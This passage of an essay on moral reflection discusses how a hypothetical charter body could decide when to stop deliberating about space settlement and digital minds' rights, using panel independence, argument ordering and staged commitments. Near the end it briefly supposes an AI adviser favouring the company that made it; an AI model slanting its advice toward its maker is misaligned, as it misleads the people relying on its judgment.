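Researchers can still catch some moral mistakes without knowing the right answer. If a philosopher would switch between the safe option and the gamble when the same outcomes are described as people "saved" rather than people who "die", at least one of the choices must be wrong, unless the wording itself matters. The charter body could test its own members this way by giving different groups the same clause in different words. If the groups voted differently, the clause would be worth discussing further, even if each group had been unanimous.

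## Judging when reflection has done enough

The members of the charter body can't wait until they know they are right, because they can observe whether a view is stable and how many people share it, but not whether it is correct. They can look for signs that more study is unlikely to change the decision. All of these signs can also appear for bad reasons, and the members should know those reasons before they rely on the signs.

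### When new arguments become rare

The simplest sign that reflection has done enough is that new inquiries stop finding anything that would reverse the verdict. Suppose the body has commissioned thirty separate inquiries since the last reversal, and none has found a reason for another. If each inquiry had a 10% chance of finding one, all thirty would fail only about 4% of the time, so the chance is probably below 10% now. But it could easily be 5%, since all thirty would then fail about 21% of the time.

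Discoveries may also become rare because there are too few researchers or because they lack the relevant training. Suppose forty researchers found twelve considerations in the first year, and after budget cuts five researchers found two in the tenth. The total fell, but each researcher found slightly more on average. The members should therefore count discoveries per researcher, and keep hiring people with new kinds of training. The biologists who met in Virginia in 2019 could have gone on for years without finding the main objection to mirror bacteria, because none of them studied immunity. Better tools could also lead to new discoveries, so the body should repeat the search whenever AI improves a great deal.

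### Shuffling the arguments

A conclusion shouldn't depend on the order in which people hear the arguments. The members can't test this on themselves, because they have already heard everything, but they can recruit new panels and give each the same arguments in a random order. A few dozen orders are enough to reveal a large effect, even though ten arguments have more than 3.6 million possible orders. If most panels that hear about suffering first give digital minds the vote, and most that hear about copying first refuse it, it is too early to answer the question permanently.

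A steady result is less reassuring if the recruits arrived with their minds made up. Someone who grew up in a house where digital minds were property will still be influenced by that, whatever order the ten arguments come in. To check for this, the body can ask for each recruit's opinion before presenting the first argument. If hardly anyone's opinion changes in any order, the test has measured their upbringing and provides little evidence about the arguments.

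### What agreement between panels is worth

Suppose five panels consider whether digital minds should have the vote, and all five say yes. The figures that follow are illustrative. The members start out thinking that yes and no are equally likely to be right, each panel is right 70% of the time, and the panels make their mistakes independently. If yes is the right answer, the chance that all five say so is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If it is the wrong answer, the chance is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The members' confidence in yes should therefore be

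0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵),

or about 99%.

If the panels share one source of error, they are either all correct or all wrong. The first report raises the members' confidence from 50% to 70%, and the other four don't change it.

In practice the members won't know which situation they are in.

| Chance that the panels share all their errors | Confidence after all five agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 1% | 97% |
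| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 70% |

A small suspicion that the panels share their errors matters this much because such panels always agree, while independent panels would be unanimous only about 17% of the time. A member who began with a 10% suspicion should raise it to about 39% after learning that all five panels agreed.

Agreement between panels doesn't support the answer if each panel does no better than a coin toss, and it counts against the answer if the panels do worse. The same is true of coherence among judgements.

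### The same reading list and the same machine

Panels that rely on the same evidence can make the same mistakes without ever meeting. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the crime scene, a thousand careful jurors may all convict. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved that as such a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher.

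Five panels with the same reading list are in much the same position. Suppose the list points to the right answer 80% of the time, and each panel interprets it correctly five times in six. A single panel is then right 70% of the time, as before. But when all five agree, their members should be only 80% confident in the answer, and agreement among a hundred panels wouldn't raise that figure. Giving the panels different lists would only partly solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a shared language, shared concepts and a shared method also make people's errors coincide, even when they vote in secret.

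AI systems seem to have this problem more than people do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The right answer was whatever most of a hundred human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation:

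*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

For nine judges this gives about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Using only one model per company didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Kohli estimated that human panels would be roughly twice as independent.

If five of the charter body's panels relied on AI advisers to the same degree, then by the formula they would provide about as much evidence as two independent panels. Using the earlier figures, agreement between two independent panels justifies about 84% confidence.

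The pattern also appears in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of three AI systems on 568 questions whose answers had become known. The average correlation was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The skilled human forecasters in the study showed no detectable sign of copying the AI systems, although the sample was too small to rule it out. But even before ChatGPT appeared, they tended to go wrong on the same kinds of question as the AI systems, so a human panel is not a perfect check on an AI system.

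These were mostly older models, and the questions had answers that researchers could check. Nobody knows how often models would make the same errors about the moral standing of digital minds. But better models may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to agree more often when they were wrong.

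The body could let some panels use AI and forbid it to others, assign different reading lists, and keep the panels apart until each has written a first report. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) recommends protecting the pool of solutions that people produce independently, because early agreement destroys it, and finds that spreading users across AI providers does not restore the lost variety. The ban on AI would need enforcing, since panels would have a good reason to break it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that AI help improves individual work, but that the work becomes more alike as more people use it. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) describes an extreme case, a toy design task in which only 6% of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100%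 of the ideas people had without it.

The members can also measure how independent their panels are by giving them factual questions with known answers and checking whether the panels make the same mistakes. This would reveal a shared adviser or misleading textbook, but could miss a moral prejudice that everybody holds.

### Would it have rejected slavery?

*For A Deep Reflection* warns about carrying slavery to the stars. The charter body can turn this warning into a test by applying its own procedure, exactly as written, to the beliefs of a society that practised slavery and seeing what conclusions it produces.

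Suppose the rules require a unanimous verdict from five panels of citizens. In Aristotle's Athens, where no slave was a citizen, the panels might well have approved of slavery unanimously, and the procedure would have failed. Now suppose the rules also require that anyone bound by a decision have an advocate of their own choosing, and that the panels answer the advocate in writing. The Athenians might still have approved of slavery, but they would have had to defend their claims about natural slaves against people who knew those claims were false. In the charter, the same rule would give digital minds an advocate before the body decides whether they can be property.

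The people who run this test already know which answer the procedure should give, and can adjust it until it does. For example, they could add a rule that every human being has equal standing, which would reject both slavery and segregation but would not protect a digital mind. To help prevent this, one team could design the procedure with slavery in mind, and another could then try it on past errors that the designers had not considered, such as imprisoning people for debt. The second team should also include some practices that past societies got right, because a procedure that condemned everything would pass a test made up only of errors.

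A harder version of the test looks at present-day practices. *For A Deep Reflection* names factory farming and the suffering of wild animals as things that people today might carry to other stars. Members will disagree about whether these are errors. But if the procedure leads them to approve of every common practice of their own time, they should suspect that it has only reproduced their existing beliefs.

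### Asking the dissenters

Before a vote, the body can ask each side to write down what would change its mind. A dissenter might say that she will support the charter if two towns governed by its rules go twenty years without mistreating their digital residents. The majority might agree to reconsider if a study shows that its measure of suffering misses most of the minds that suffer. Answers like these give the members something to investigate, and if the findings don't change the verdict, the members have a better reason to stop deliberating.

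Asking members what would change their minds can produce empty answers. Someone may ask for evidence that nobody could collect, or offer to reconsider only if something happens that she knows won't. Some people disagree only about values, and no observation would move them. If the dissenters resigned years ago, the remaining members will easily agree on what would change their minds, so the body should also ask the people who left.

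Dissenters deserve this attention because some members of a group can be right even when the majority is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test of fifteen AI models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The test had an answer key to show which models were right, but the charter body has none, so it has to read the minority reports.

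### Long arguments and contact with the world

The reader of *For A Deep Reflection* who wanted reflection and expansion to happen at the same time worried that mistakes accumulate when people reason for a long time without checking their conclusions against the world.

If an argument has twenty steps and each is 95% reliable, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With five such steps, the chance is about 77%. This is a reason to distrust conclusions reached at the top of a long deliberation ladder, and to prefer a charter that depends on few assumptions.

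However, a failed step doesn't always make the conclusion false. If two independent twenty-step arguments support the same clause, and either would be enough, the chance that at least one holds is about 59%. People can also find mistakes without leaving their desks, as the immunologists did with mirror bacteria.

A better reply is to accept the objection but point out that contact with the world doesn't require expansion across the galaxy. Small, reversible trials can supply much of the evidence. The body could found several towns in the solar system under different versions of the charter, following Arel's suggestion of societies that run side by side. If such trials exposed four out of every five faulty steps and people corrected them, the reliability of each step would rise from 95% to 99%, and the chance that all twenty hold would rise to about 82%.

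The towns could show whether fixed seats for digital minds lead to deadlock, whether inspectors take bribes, whether settlers obey a limit on copying, and whether people hate living under a rule that seemed fair when it was proposed.

Trials are much worse at detecting rare disasters. If ten towns each last twenty years without a civil war, that makes 200 town-years without one, which is good evidence that the risk for each town is below about 1.5% a year. A risk of 0.1% a year could easily go unnoticed, but a colony that faced it for a thousand years would have about a 63% chance of at least one war. Trials also can't show how people behave when nobody can intervene, because everyone in the towns knows that Earth is watching and can change the rules.

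No trial can settle whether a vast number of barely happy lives is better than a smaller number of very happy ones. People might visit both societies and still disagree about which was worth creating. Digital minds might also say they are content because their makers designed them to say so. Some trials are reversible only for the experimenters. If the body creates a million digital minds to test a voting system and then switches them off, it can't undo the test for those minds.

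### Committing in part

The members don't have to choose between approving the whole charter and approving nothing. Ord, too, would let humanity act before its reflection is complete, provided it is confident enough before each bold step. How much confidence is enough depends on the step. If a step would gain *G* compared with waiting when it is right, and lose *L* when it is wrong, the members should take it once their confidence is above

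*L* / (*G* + *L*).

For a town on Mars, a mistake might lose about as much as a success would gain, so the threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% for a permanent rule about who owns the galaxy, where a mistake might lose nine times what a success would gain. Under the break-even calculation for delay, both the loss and the gain have to include what the members would lose by waiting.

In staged approval, the body authorises one step and states in advance what has to happen before the next. This lets it act on settled questions while it studies the rest. But each stage creates people with an interest in the next one. Once ten thousand settlers have trained for a voyage, the body's members will find it hard to tell them that the conditions haven't been met. Conditions that anyone can verify, such as a number of years without a certain kind of crime, are harder to reinterpret than a promise to proceed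 when the time seems right.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. It forces a new decision, though not always a thoughtful one. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. The tax would still expire every April if Parliament did not renew it each year.

Distance is a more serious problem for the charter. If permission expires for a colony a hundred light-years away, the settlers will hear the news a century late and may ignore it. Sunset clauses work best on unused permissions and on powers exercised close to home, such as those of the inspectors who enforce the ban on departures.

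For anything farther away, the members can reserve resources instead. If stars were evenly spread, a sphere around the sun with a tenth of the radius of a larger one would contain a thousandth of its stars. The body could open only the smaller sphere to settlement and leave the rest unclaimed, which would limit a mistake to a thousandth of the stars at stake. This limit holds only if the first settlers can't launch their own ships, so even a small colony is a large commitment if it has a shipyard.

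### Signs that the process has failed

Reflection can go wrong by never ending. One reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed that society should perhaps always keep its answer provisional, because a grand vision that seemed excellent might turn out to be narrow and pitiable. Another doubted that "we" could ever reach a useful consensus. If both are right, a body that waits for agreement will never act, and it will leave space unsettled without ever having voted to do so. Its members can stay open to changing their minds indefinitely, but they still need a rule for acting while some people disagree.

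An extension is easy to defend when it has a definite purpose, as when a convention adds a month to finish a treaty. The members should worry if the reason changes every time, if earlier questions are still unanswered, or if the officials recommending more study would lose their jobs without it. Before each extension, the body can write down which question the extra time is meant to answer and what answer would end the delay, so that outsiders can later check whether the body kept to those terms.

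The people who oversee a delay may also come to benefit most from it. In August 2026, Arel, an advocate of comprehensive reflection, wrote in a post that he was worried certain international agreements might lead to permanent dictatorships. Critics of comprehensive reflection have the same fear.

The process may also reach a conclusion that suits whoever ran it. Suppose the shipowners paid for the inquiry, and it recommends opening the stars to anyone who owns a ship. Before reading the report, the members thought there was a 20% chance that the owners controlled the result. A controlled inquiry would favour the owners 95% of the time, and an honest one might do so half the time. The members should now raise their estimate to about 32%. If the inquiry had gone against the owners, the members should have lowered it to about 2%.

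A convenient conclusion can therefore still be right, and the members would be foolish to reject it just because it is convenient. But they should repeat the work with different sponsors before making the conclusion permanent. They should do the same when salaried researchers recommend another thirty years of research, or when an AI adviser favours the company that made it.

### The charter body decides

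After fifteen years of study, the members of the charter body vote on each clause separately.

| Clause | What the checks found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may amend the charter. | The same clause would have made slavery permanent. | Reject it. |
| Nobody may own a being that can suffer. | Panels with different reading lists and no shared AI adviser agreed, whatever the order of the arguments. | Adopt it now. Repeal requires nine-tenths of the votes. |
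| Digital minds have equal votes. | The verdict depended on which argument the panels heard first. | Try a fixed share of seats in the solar system. The rule expires after twenty years. |
| Settlers may travel to the nearest stars. | Dissenters named a test that the body could carry out. | Allow one settlement, without a shipyard, if the test succeeds. |
| Whoever arrives first owns a star. | The panels disagreed, and the inquiry that favoured the clause had shipowners as sponsors. | Reserve all other stars and recognise no claims. |

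To pass the test for the first settlement, two towns in the solar system must follow the rules for twenty years, with no proven case of anyone owning or torturing a digital mind. Inspectors from states without ships will judge the result. If either town fails, the body must publish the reason and restart the twenty years under revised rules.

All other departures remain banned for twenty-five years. The members can extend the ban by a simple majority, but they must name the question they want to answer. If two extensions in a row end with their questions unanswered, an assembly chosen by lot from all the member states decides whether the ban continues. The inspectors' powers expire on the same date as the ban, and extending them requires a separate vote.

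The states with ships vote against the plan. They state for the record that they expect a rival outside the body to claim the nearest stars within ten years, and the majority agrees to reopen the decision within a month if such a rival launches a ship.
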